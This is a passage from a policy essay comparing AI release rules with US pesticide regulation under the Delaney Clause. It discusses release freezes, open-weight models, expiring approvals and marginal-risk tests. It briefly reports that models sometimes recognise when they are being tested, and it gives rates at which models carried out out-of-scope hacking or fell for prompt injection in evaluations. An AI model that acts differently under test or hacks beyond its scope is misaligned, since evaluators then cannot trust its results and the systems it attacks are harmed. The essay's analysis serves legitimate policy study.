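| January 2026 | 154.2 | 154.2 | 146.5 | 148.2 |
| February | 156.6 | 154.2 | 146.5 | 148.2 |
| March | 157.7 | 154.2 | 146.5 | 148.2 |
| April | 159.4 | 154.2 | 146.5 | 151.6 |

If the freeze had covered open releases and every developer had obeyed it, DeepSeek-V3.2 would have remained the best open model. Firms that switched to better models during the year would have had to keep their old ones, and the errors and accidents that newer models avoid would have continued. But people intent on misuse would not have got Kimi K3, and they would have had DeepSeek-V3.2 with or without the freeze. Such a freeze would therefore probably have raised everyday harm and lowered the risk of a serious attack. As with hosted models, which effect is larger depends on the chance of a catastrophe.

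If developers outside the rule's reach had carried on during the freeze, the closed models' lead would have shrunk from 7.7 points in December to 6.0 in January and 2.6 in April. With no freeze, the actual lead in April was still 7.8 points. Open models gained about 1.3 points a month over this period, and at that pace they would have caught up with the frozen closed models around the end of June. CAISI's tests suggest about the same date, since the agency judged GLM-5.2, released on 16 June, to be similar to GPT-5.2.

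By July, the best hacking model available to the public would probably have been an open one. AISI found that GLM-5.2 got about as far through the simulated company network as Opus 4.5, the strongest closed model of 2025 on that test, and Kimi K3 got further than GLM-5.2. Firms would also have had less and less reason to pay for a hosted model. Attackers would have had the same tools as without the freeze, while more of everyone else's work would have moved to models that nobody monitors. This version of the freeze probably raises total risk and is the closest AI comes to the hops case.

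The date is uncertain because each score could be wrong by several points, which is enough to move the date by months. The calculation also assumes that open models would have improved just as fast with no new closed models to follow. If they had improved half as fast, they would have caught up around the end of December.

### Whether open models depend on closed ones

Open developers can learn from closed models by copying published methods, aiming for abilities that a closed model has shown to be possible, or training on a closed model's answers, which is called distillation. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* covers an American accusation that Moonshot distilled one of Anthropic's models. A freeze on releases would cut off this supply of answers, because outsiders can't question an unreleased model.

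On Epoch's index, open models have stayed about three or four months behind closed ones since 2023, as they might if open developers were following closed ones. But the lag would also be steady if both groups were improving for the same reasons, such as better chips and shared research. If open developers depend heavily on closed ones, a freeze on new closed models would also slow open models, which are the hardest to control. That is a strong argument for a freeze. Open models would still improve, though, because their developers could learn from the closed models already on sale until they caught up.

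Some closed products also depend on open models. Anysphere built its own coding model on Kimi K2.5, for example, so a rule that stopped open releases would slow such products too.

### Time for defenders to prepare

The best argument against a freeze that exempts open developers is that defenders would lose their head start. AISI describes the lag of four to seven months between closed and open models as preparation time, in which security staff can use the strongest closed models to fix flaws before an equally capable model becomes available without safeguards. In the freeze where open releases continue, that time would have disappeared by about June.

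The preparation time helps only if defenders act on it. Epoch found that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes. It did this for six releases, at about $1,000 each. A stronger model might help Firefox's developers find flaws earlier, but even under a freeze they could reduce this danger by delivering fixes faster.

Defenders and attackers may not benefit equally from open models. The Next Web quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, as saying that the systems that stop one attack can prevent millions more. A critic in the same article calls this overstated, because a ransomware group can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. The Hugging Face case shows that an open model can help a capable defender, but few organisations have Hugging Face's expertise or computing power.

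A freeze also needn't take strong hosted models away from defenders. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview out of general release and offered it to selected organisations for defensive work. A rule that blocked only public releases could allow the same arrangement and preserve much of defenders' time to prepare. Hospitals and small firms would benefit less because they are unlikely to be selected, though they would still benefit from fixes to the software they use.

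### Whether open releases would continue

Late in 2026 the strongest Chinese developers were becoming more cautious, so open releases might have slowed anyway. Ding and Anderson report that in October China's Ministry of Commerce proposed an export ban on AI tools capable of attacking critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets. The draft could also restrict the use abroad of models deemed "world-leading". Alibaba then released its newest flagship Qwen model without weights, and Tencent and Moonshot reduced the hacking abilities of their latest models. According to a Bulgarian news article, *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*, DeepSeek said in December that it might withhold the weights of a model at or above the frontier in a dangerous area unless its own analysis documented a margin of safety.

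If these policies last, a freeze on closed models in the United States and Europe would be less likely to put open ones in the lead. But the policies may not last, because China's rule is a draft, DeepSeek's policy is voluntary, and any developer that wants more users has a reason to release what its rivals hold back. The same Bulgarian article cites an analysis of 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies, in which only 3.6 percent had published safety test results. The policies also apply only to future releases, so the hackers in CrowdStrike's report can keep their copies of whichever DeepSeek model they were using.

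## Rules that avoid protecting older products

The Delaney Clause protected older pesticides because the EPA used it to refuse new tolerances but never to revoke old ones. A regulator could avoid this by enforcing the ban against old products too, by holding old and new products to the same small limit, by approving a new product if it replaces a riskier one, or by giving every approval an end date. The United States has tried some version of each in regulating pesticides. For AI, any of them could work on hosted models, which a developer can change or switch off, but they would have little effect on open-weight copies that people have already downloaded.

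### Enforcing the ban against old products

In October 1988 the EPA announced that it would overlook very small cancer risks from pesticides in processed food. Under this policy it kept the existing tolerances for benomyl, mancozeb, phosmet and trifluralin, although it had found that all four caused cancer in tests. In May 1989 the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, joined the consumer group Public Citizen, the state of California and others in petitioning the agency to revoke these and several other tolerances. The EPA refused to revoke the four, and the petitioners went to court.

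The petitioners won in July 1992. The court's opinion, published in Environmental Law Reporter as *Les v. Reilly* (1992), held that once the EPA had found that a pesticide induced cancer, the Delaney clause left it no discretion, however small the risk. The agency argued that Congress had not meant to regulate pesticides so rigidly. The judges conceded that the debates over the 1958 law did not focus on pesticides, but pointed out that Representative Delaney had been reacting to the FDA's approval of small amounts of Aramite, a carcinogenic pesticide, in food.

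The EPA also cited the National Research Council committee's finding that the clause could bar one pesticide while a more dangerous one stayed legal because its residues didn't concentrate in processed food. The court replied that any change was "for Congress to direct".

The ruling ended the legal protection for old pesticides, but little happened to them. The Los Angeles Times' *Zero-Risk Pesticide Policy Is Left Intact by Justices* reported that the Supreme Court let the decision stand and that EPA officials thought at least 32 pesticides might face bans. In a 1993 notice, the EPA was still asking for comments on which uses the ruling affected. According to Turner's *Delaney Lives! Reports of Delaney's Death Are Greatly Exaggerated* (1998), the EPA ordered the revocation of the four pesticides' processed-food tolerances in July 1993, but in several cases the manufacturers obtained stays,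 which suspended the orders. By August 1996, when Congress changed the law, only three revocations were final. One was for mancozeb in a single kind of grain bran, and the other two were for propylene oxide and simazine, which had not been part of the case.

More revocations would have followed. To settle a second lawsuit, the EPA agreed to decide within 18 months whether to revoke 53 processed-food tolerances for 35 pesticides, and within five years whether to revoke about 83 linked tolerances for raw foods. A court approved the settlement in February 1995, so the 18-month deadline fell at about the time Congress acted. Congress changed the clause when it was about to remove older pesticides, after leaving it alone for nearly four decades while it mostly blocked new ones.

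It is hard to say whether full enforcement would have made food safer, because so few revocations took effect that nobody could observe what farmers would switch to. William Reilly, who ran the EPA when the court ruled, warned that growers would replace low-risk pesticides with more harmful ones. The committee had calculated that replacing benomyl with captan and mancozeb on apples raised the estimated fungicide risk by more than a quarter. But mancozeb was losing tolerances under the same ruling, so growers might have had to use something else. According to the Los Angeles Times (1992), a spokesman for the California Farm Bureau said that the state's farmers didn't use the four chemicals widely on food for processing and could probably find substitutes. The state's pesticide department counted about 40 processed crops on which growers used benomyl and about 36 on which they used trifluralin.

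Advocates of enforcement saw no reason to weaken the clause just because the EPA had applied it unevenly. Food & Water, a Vermont group that opposed the 1996 law, complained that 35 pesticides about to be banned would now stay in use. Jim Turner, a consumer lawyer who had long defended the clause, thought the paradox rested on a misreading of the law, because the flow-through provision already allowed carcinogenic residues in processed food up to the limit for the raw crop. The EPA could therefore have raised the raw limit to cover any processed residue it considered harmless.

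In the invented raisin example, the raw-grape limit was 10 parts per million and the EPA wanted a separate limit of 30 for raisins. On Turner's argument, it could have set the grape limit at 30, and the Delaney Clause would not have applied. The same approach would have let the agency approve fosetyl Al on hops. Turner's best evidence is the EPA's 1994 decision that mancozeb on raisins needed no processed-food tolerance after all, because processors wash raisins and they end up with less residue than the grapes.

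Turner was right that the EPA's own policies made the paradox worse than the statute required. His remedy has a drawback, though, because a higher limit on grapes also makes it legal to sell fresh grapes with more residue. An NRDC lawyer whom Turner quotes already considered it a flaw that limits on raw crops were sometimes 100 times the actual residues. A court might also have rejected a limit the EPA raised only to get around the clause.

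For AI, enforcing a ban on old products would mean removing every older model that fails the same test that keeps a new model off the market. Developers could comply quickly, as Anthropic did when it switched off two hosted models in June 2026. The delays would come from lawyers and customers. Thousands of businesses may have built products on the older model, and they would have the same reasons as the makers of mancozeb to seek a stay.

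The committee recommended that the EPA deal with all the oncogenic pesticides on a crop together, so that growers couldn't replace one with another that was worse. It estimated that lowering the residue limits for all the fungicides on each crop could cut their total risk by up to half, with only modest adjustments by farmers. An AI regulator could likewise review all the models people use for one purpose, such as writing code, at the same time. If it acted first on whichever developer had supplied the most test results, it would penalise openness and push customers toward models that nobody had examined.

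### One limit for old and new products

In *Regulating Pesticides in Food*, the committee recommended a negligible-risk standard, but only if the EPA applied it to all pesticides and all foods. By the committee's figures, the standard would have removed 98 percent of the estimated risk, compared with 55 percent for a ban covering processed foods and their parent crops. Relaxing the rule only for new products would have let in fosetyl Al but left most of the risk in place.

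In 1988, the EPA tried to adopt the standard without waiting for Congress. Under its policy, it would approve a pesticide in processed food if the lifetime cancer risk was below 1 in 1 million. Bauer reports that the agency might also have approved riskier pesticides if their benefits were large enough, while Turner says the Delaney Clause would still have barred those from processed food. On either account, the policy would have allowed fosetyl Al on hops, whose estimated risk was far below that limit.

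A court had already rejected the same idea for colourings. In 1986 the FDA approved two colourings for cosmetics, although animal tests linked them to cancer, because it put the risks at 1 in 9 million and 1 in 19 billion. In *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987), a federal appeals court ruled that the Delaney Clause for colour additives had no exception for trivial risks. The judges reached this conclusion "with some reluctance", according to the text on Justia. They limited their ruling to colourings, which they thought Congress had considered of little value, and the EPA hoped that courts would allow an exception for pesticides in food. In *Les v. Reilly*, another appeals court applied the same reasoning to food additives because the wording of the two clauses was almost the same.

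Legislators need to write any flexibility into a zero-tolerance law from the beginning. If they leave out an exception, a regulator probably can't add one later, even when its scientists and the judges agree that the result is foolish.

The Food Quality Protection Act of 1996 provided it. The act took all pesticide residues out of the legal definition of a food additive, so the Delaney Clause stopped applying to them, though it still covers other additives. Every residue, on raw or processed food and from an old or new pesticide, now had to meet a standard of "reasonable certainty" of no harm, which the House committee took to mean a lifetime risk of 1 in 1 million for most carcinogens. The EPA had to review all existing tolerances against this standard within ten years. It also had to add a tenfold safety margin for infants and children unless data showed that they didn't need it. James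 Wilson, writing in the magazine Resources, expected newer and probably safer pesticides to replace some old ones and food prices to rise slightly. Daniel Byrd, a toxicology consultant writing for the Cato Institute, feared that the stricter standard would drive more than half of all agricultural pesticides off the market.

### What number could serve for AI

The figure of 1 in 1 million was useful because the EPA could apply one formula, exposure times potency, to every pesticide. The results might be wrong by a factor of 100, but the errors were roughly comparable across pesticides. No agreed formula exists for estimating the chance that an AI model will contribute to a catastrophe.

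The pesticide limit, a lifetime cancer risk of 1 in 1 million, doesn't help much with AI models. For about 250 million Americans, it comes to 250 cancers over 70 years, or about 3.6 a year. If a regulator counted each cancer as a death and allowed an AI model the same number of deaths a year, it would have to accept a 7 percent chance each year of an incident that killed 50 people. For an incident that killed a million people, the permitted chance would be about 1 in 280,000 a year. Many people would find the 7 percent limit far too lax, and nobody could tell whether a model met the 1 in 280,000 limit.

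Testing can't establish probabilities that small either. To show with 95 percent confidence that something happens in fewer than 1 in 1 million uses, a tester needs about 3 million runs without seeing it. Even if no task had received a serious flag, OpenAI's simulation of 54,218 coding tasks, one of the largest tests of this kind, could only have shown a rate below about 1 in 18,000. These calculations also assume that the test runs resemble real use, which is doubtful when models sometimes recognise tests and the main danger is a determined attacker.

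A workable limit would therefore have to apply to something testers can measure, such as the failure rate on a fixed set of tests. Suppose a regulator allowed no more than 10 percent on the prompt-injection test that OpenAI reported for both of its models. The newer model, GPT-6 Astra, would pass at 8.5 percent, but the older GPT-5.6 Sol would fail at 27 percent, and OpenAI would have to improve Sol's safeguards or withdraw it. Under a 10 percent limit on completed attacks in AISI's out-of-scope hacking test, Sol would pass at 6.3 percent of runs and Astra would fail at 29.2 percent. If the regulator imposed both limits, neither model could stay on sale without changes.

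The results would also depend on how the regulator wrote the test. AISI tested models without the filters that customers face, and changing the instructions made a large difference. The regulator would have to say whether the limit applied to the bare model or to the product with its safeguards. The product seems the better choice for a hosted model, since that is what people use, but the limit has to apply to the bare model when the weights are open, because anyone can remove the safeguards.

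Any such limit would be somewhat arbitrary, as 1 in 1 million was. Regulators could remove useful models by setting it too low or allow avoidable harm by setting it too high. But older models wouldn't be exempt if the regulator applied the same test to every model on the same date. Riskier older models could still stay in use if the test measured the wrong thing. The Delaney Clause didn't cover dangerous pesticides that didn't concentrate in processed food, and a rule based only on prompt injection wouldn't cover a model that was hard to trick but good at breaking into networks.

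### Approving a product that replaces a riskier one

A regulator could instead judge a new product by what it would replace. The committee noted that a negligible-risk standard would let the EPA do this by approving a new chemical with a slight cancer risk if farmers would use it in place of more hazardous ones.

The 1996 law contains a narrow provision of this kind. The EPA may allow a carcinogenic residue above the usual limit if using the pesticide protects consumers from a greater health risk than the residue poses, or avoids a significant disruption of the food supply. The House committee gave the example of a fungicide that might keep aflatoxin, a poison made by moulds, out of food. Wilson doubted that companies would use the provision. He estimated that it could at most double the permitted residue, and that applicants would need unusually precise studies of how much people ate. A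 company could instead get up to a fortyfold increase by showing that its product did no harm below a certain dose. So the provision probably offers little evidence on how well such a test works.

The main difficulty is forecasting the displacement rate, the share of the new product's use that replaces use of the old one. If a regulator approves a product half as risky as the old one, expecting a rate of 0.9, but the true rate is 0.3, total risk goes up.

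A regulator could avoid relying on the forecast by approving the new product on condition that the old one leaves the market. This would have been awkward for pesticides, because competing products often belonged to different companies. Rhone-Poulenc made fosetyl Al but had no power to withdraw mancozeb, which was defended by Du Pont, Rohm and Haas and Elf Atochem, among others. With AI models, the same developer often owns both the old model and the new one. OpenAI could offer to retire GPT-5.6 Sol three months after releasing a safer successor, and the regulator could hold it to the offer. Some customers would leave for a competitor's model, so the regulator would also need to know how risky that model was.

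AI policy has used a related idea, marginal risk, mainly in arguments about open-weight models. In 2024 Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues proposed a way to assess it in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. An assessor identifies a specific threat, such as a phishing campaign, and works out how serious it already is without open models and how well existing defences cope. The assessor then looks for evidence that open models make the threat worse, asks how easily defenders could adapt, and states the remaining uncertainties. They concluded that existing research wasn't good enough to establish how much risk open models added in areas such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. The open models of 2024 were far weaker than those of 2026, but the method doesn't depend on any particular model.

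Some developers have applied the same reasoning to their own safeguards. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 let the company adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable protection. The company said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Anthropic's safety policy of October 2024 contained a similar clause, on the grounds that the company would add little to the risk once a rival had released a dangerous model.

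These clauses respond to the same problem as the displacement test. If a cautious company refuses to sell a model and its customers buy a riskier one elsewhere, the caution has made things worse. The argument for these clauses is weaker when the cautious company's model is more capable than the rival's, because attackers would gain something they couldn't get from the rival. It also assumes the rival's model will stay on sale. Lowering safeguards in response may make it less likely that anyone forces the rival to raise its own.

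### When each release is judged against the last

The main objection to marginal-risk tests is that each approval can raise the baseline for the next model. Suppose a regulator measures risk on an index, with the riskiest model on sale at 100, and approves any new model that is no more than 20 percent riskier than the riskiest one already available. If three companies then release models at the limit, one after another, the highest risk on sale rises to 120, then 144, then about 173.

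| Release | Developer | Riskiest model already on sale | New model's risk | Increase since the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Company A | 100 | 120 | 20 percent |
| 2 | Company B | 120 | 144 | 44 percent |
| 3 | Company C | 144 | 173 | 73 percent |
| 4 | Company A | 173 | 207 | 107 percent |
| 5 | Company B | 207 | 249 | 149 percent |
| 10 | Company A | 516 | 619 | 519 percent |

The regulator would never have approved a model at 619 when the riskiest one on sale was at 100, yet it approves one after ten steps, and at each step the company can truthfully say that its model added only a little risk. Frontier developers sometimes release several models in a year, so ten steps might not take long. The test also gives each company a reason to welcome a careless release by a rival, since that release raises the limit for everyone.

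Standards drift less under clauses like OpenAI's, because a company that must stay more protective than its rival can't set a new low itself. But these clauses can still let a company weaken strong safeguards until they are close to the weakest ones. Suppose a company's filters stop 99 of every 100 dangerous requests and a rival releases a model whose filters stop 90. The company could relax its filters to stop 92 and still be more protective than the rival, but 8 dangerous requests in 100 would get through instead of 1.

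A fixed baseline stops the drift. The regulator could permanently refuse anything above 120, or compare models only with non-AI sources, as the American state laws do when they define catastrophic risk. But a fixed baseline can bring back the Delaney paradox. Suppose an open-weight model at 200 is already in circulation, from a developer the regulator can't reach. A hosted model at 150 would draw some users away from it, but the fixed limit keeps the hosted model out.

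The regulator could solve both problems by approving a model above the limit only if it lowers the total risk, rather than if it adds only a little. The hosted model at 150 would qualify only if every 100 uses of it replaced more than 75 uses of the open one, and if it brought no dangerous new ability. Because each approval has to reduce the total, approvals can't add up to a large increase. The total could still rise if the forecasts of how much use of the open model would be replaced are too optimistic, so the regulator would have to check afterwards what people actually switched from. Attackers would mostly stay with the open model, and the harm they do shouldn't count as harm the hosted one prevents.

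This arrangement resembles the 1996 pesticide law, which sets a fixed limit for all products, with a narrow exception for those that reduce a greater risk. If Wilson was right that almost nobody would use the exception, an AI version would have to require simpler evidence, such as a signed commitment to retire the older model.

### Approvals that expire

The other three designs depend on someone examining the older product, and an agency with a queue of new applications will tend to put that off. In 1988 fewer than 2 percent of the older pesticide chemicals had been through modern testing. Congress responded that year with a five-phase timetable that allowed seven to nine years for re-registering every pesticide with an active ingredient first registered before November 1984. Byrd complained that the EPA kept missing many of the deadlines.

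The review under the 1996 law was larger and better organised. The EPA listed 9,728 tolerances and exemptions, and Congress required it to review a third by August 1999, another third by August 2002 and the rest by August 2006, or nearly a thousand a year. Congress also raised the fees that manufacturers paid so the agency could hire more staff. By its own later count, the EPA decided about 99 percent of the cases by the final deadline, and recommended revoking roughly 3,200 tolerances and changing about 1,200 more. The review shows that a regulator can work through thousands of old approvals if it has a deadline, money and a standard that doesn't force it to ban everything. The totals don't measure how much the risk fell, however, because some revoked tolerances may have covered uses that farmers had already abandoned.

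An expiry date puts the burden of acting on the seller rather than the agency. If the EPA missed a review deadline, the old tolerance stayed in force, so delay helped the manufacturer. If the tolerance had instead expired in August 2006 unless the manufacturer showed that it met the new standard, the manufacturer would have wanted a quick decision. Huber described the same contrast between standard setting and screening, and an expiry date in effect screens old products again.

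Under an expiry rule, a developer could sell a frontier model for a fixed period and renew only if the model passed the current tests for new models. In the earlier hypothetical example, model A met its company's limit in 2025 but would have exceeded it under the better testing methods of 2026. A one-year expiry rule would have required its developer to retest it and either add safeguards or withdraw it. Customers could not have kept using A unchanged while the safer model B stayed off the market.

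The period between reviews would have to be short, because hosted models such as Claude Opus 3 may be on sale for less than two years. A ten-year review would miss such models. Over a 22-month life, a one-year approval would require one retest and a six-month approval would require three. It might work better to require retesting whenever a developer adopts a new test for its next model, with a deadline of, say, 90 days to run that test on every model it still sells. The European code of practice already commits its signatories to periodic reassessment, but the American state laws leave the timing to the companies.

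Expiry also limits the damage if a regulator wrongly blocks a safer successor. If approvals last one year, an older model that can't pass current tests can stay in use for at most another year, even if its replacement is blocked.

The few skilled testers would have to split their time between retesting older models and testing new releases. If ten developers each kept five models on sale and retested them twice a year, evaluators would have 100 extra assessments a year. Apollo Research had only a few days to test GPT-6 Astra before its release, so outside evaluators probably have little time to spare. Developers would retire some older models early to avoid the expense of retesting, which would usually lower risk but would upset customers who had built products on them.

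The regulator would also need a rule for its own delays. If approvals lapsed while it was still reviewing a developer's results, customers might have to switch to something worse. Extending approvals for developers who submitted their results on time would prevent this without rewarding those who didn't.

### Which designs reach open-weight models

All four designs depend on someone being able to withdraw or change a product. Once a developer has released an open-weight model, a regulator can do this only through the companies that host it.

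| Design | Hosted models | Open-weight models already released |
|---|---|---|
| Enforce the ban against old products | Developer withdraws the model | Hosting companies drop it, private copies remain |
| One limit for old and new | Developer adds safeguards or withdraws the model | Hosting companies add filters or drop it, private copies remain |
| Approve a product that replaces a riskier one | Developer can retire the older model in exchange | Nobody can retire it, but some users may switch |
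| Retesting or expiry | Approval lapses if the model fails | Hosting companies stop offering it, private copies remain |

A rule requiring hosting companies to drop any model that failed a retest would be of some use. Most American requests on OpenRouter in August 2026 went to open-weight models, so the rule could affect a lot of traffic at once. Like other measures taken after release, it would mostly affect firms doing ordinary work. Firms that can run the models themselves might do so, which would make their use harder to monitor.

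Because an open release can't expire, a regulator would have to allow in advance for what people will learn to do with the model. Model A's score rose by 25 points in a year as testing methods improved. If the regulator expected a rise of that size over an open model's life and wanted to keep the score from exceeding 40 percent, it would have to refuse any open release that scored above 15. It could still allow a hosted model to score up to 40, because it could retest that model later. An open model with no dangerous abilities would pass under either limit.

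The stricter limit would block some new open models while older ones with higher scores remained in circulation. Refusing a model that behaves better than the ones people already run could keep the worse ones in use. A regulator can't withdraw those copies, so it can reduce their use only by letting something safer compete with them. That could be a hosted model cheap enough to win over firms that choose open models for their price, or a new open model that fixes the older ones' everyday failures without adding to what an attacker can do.
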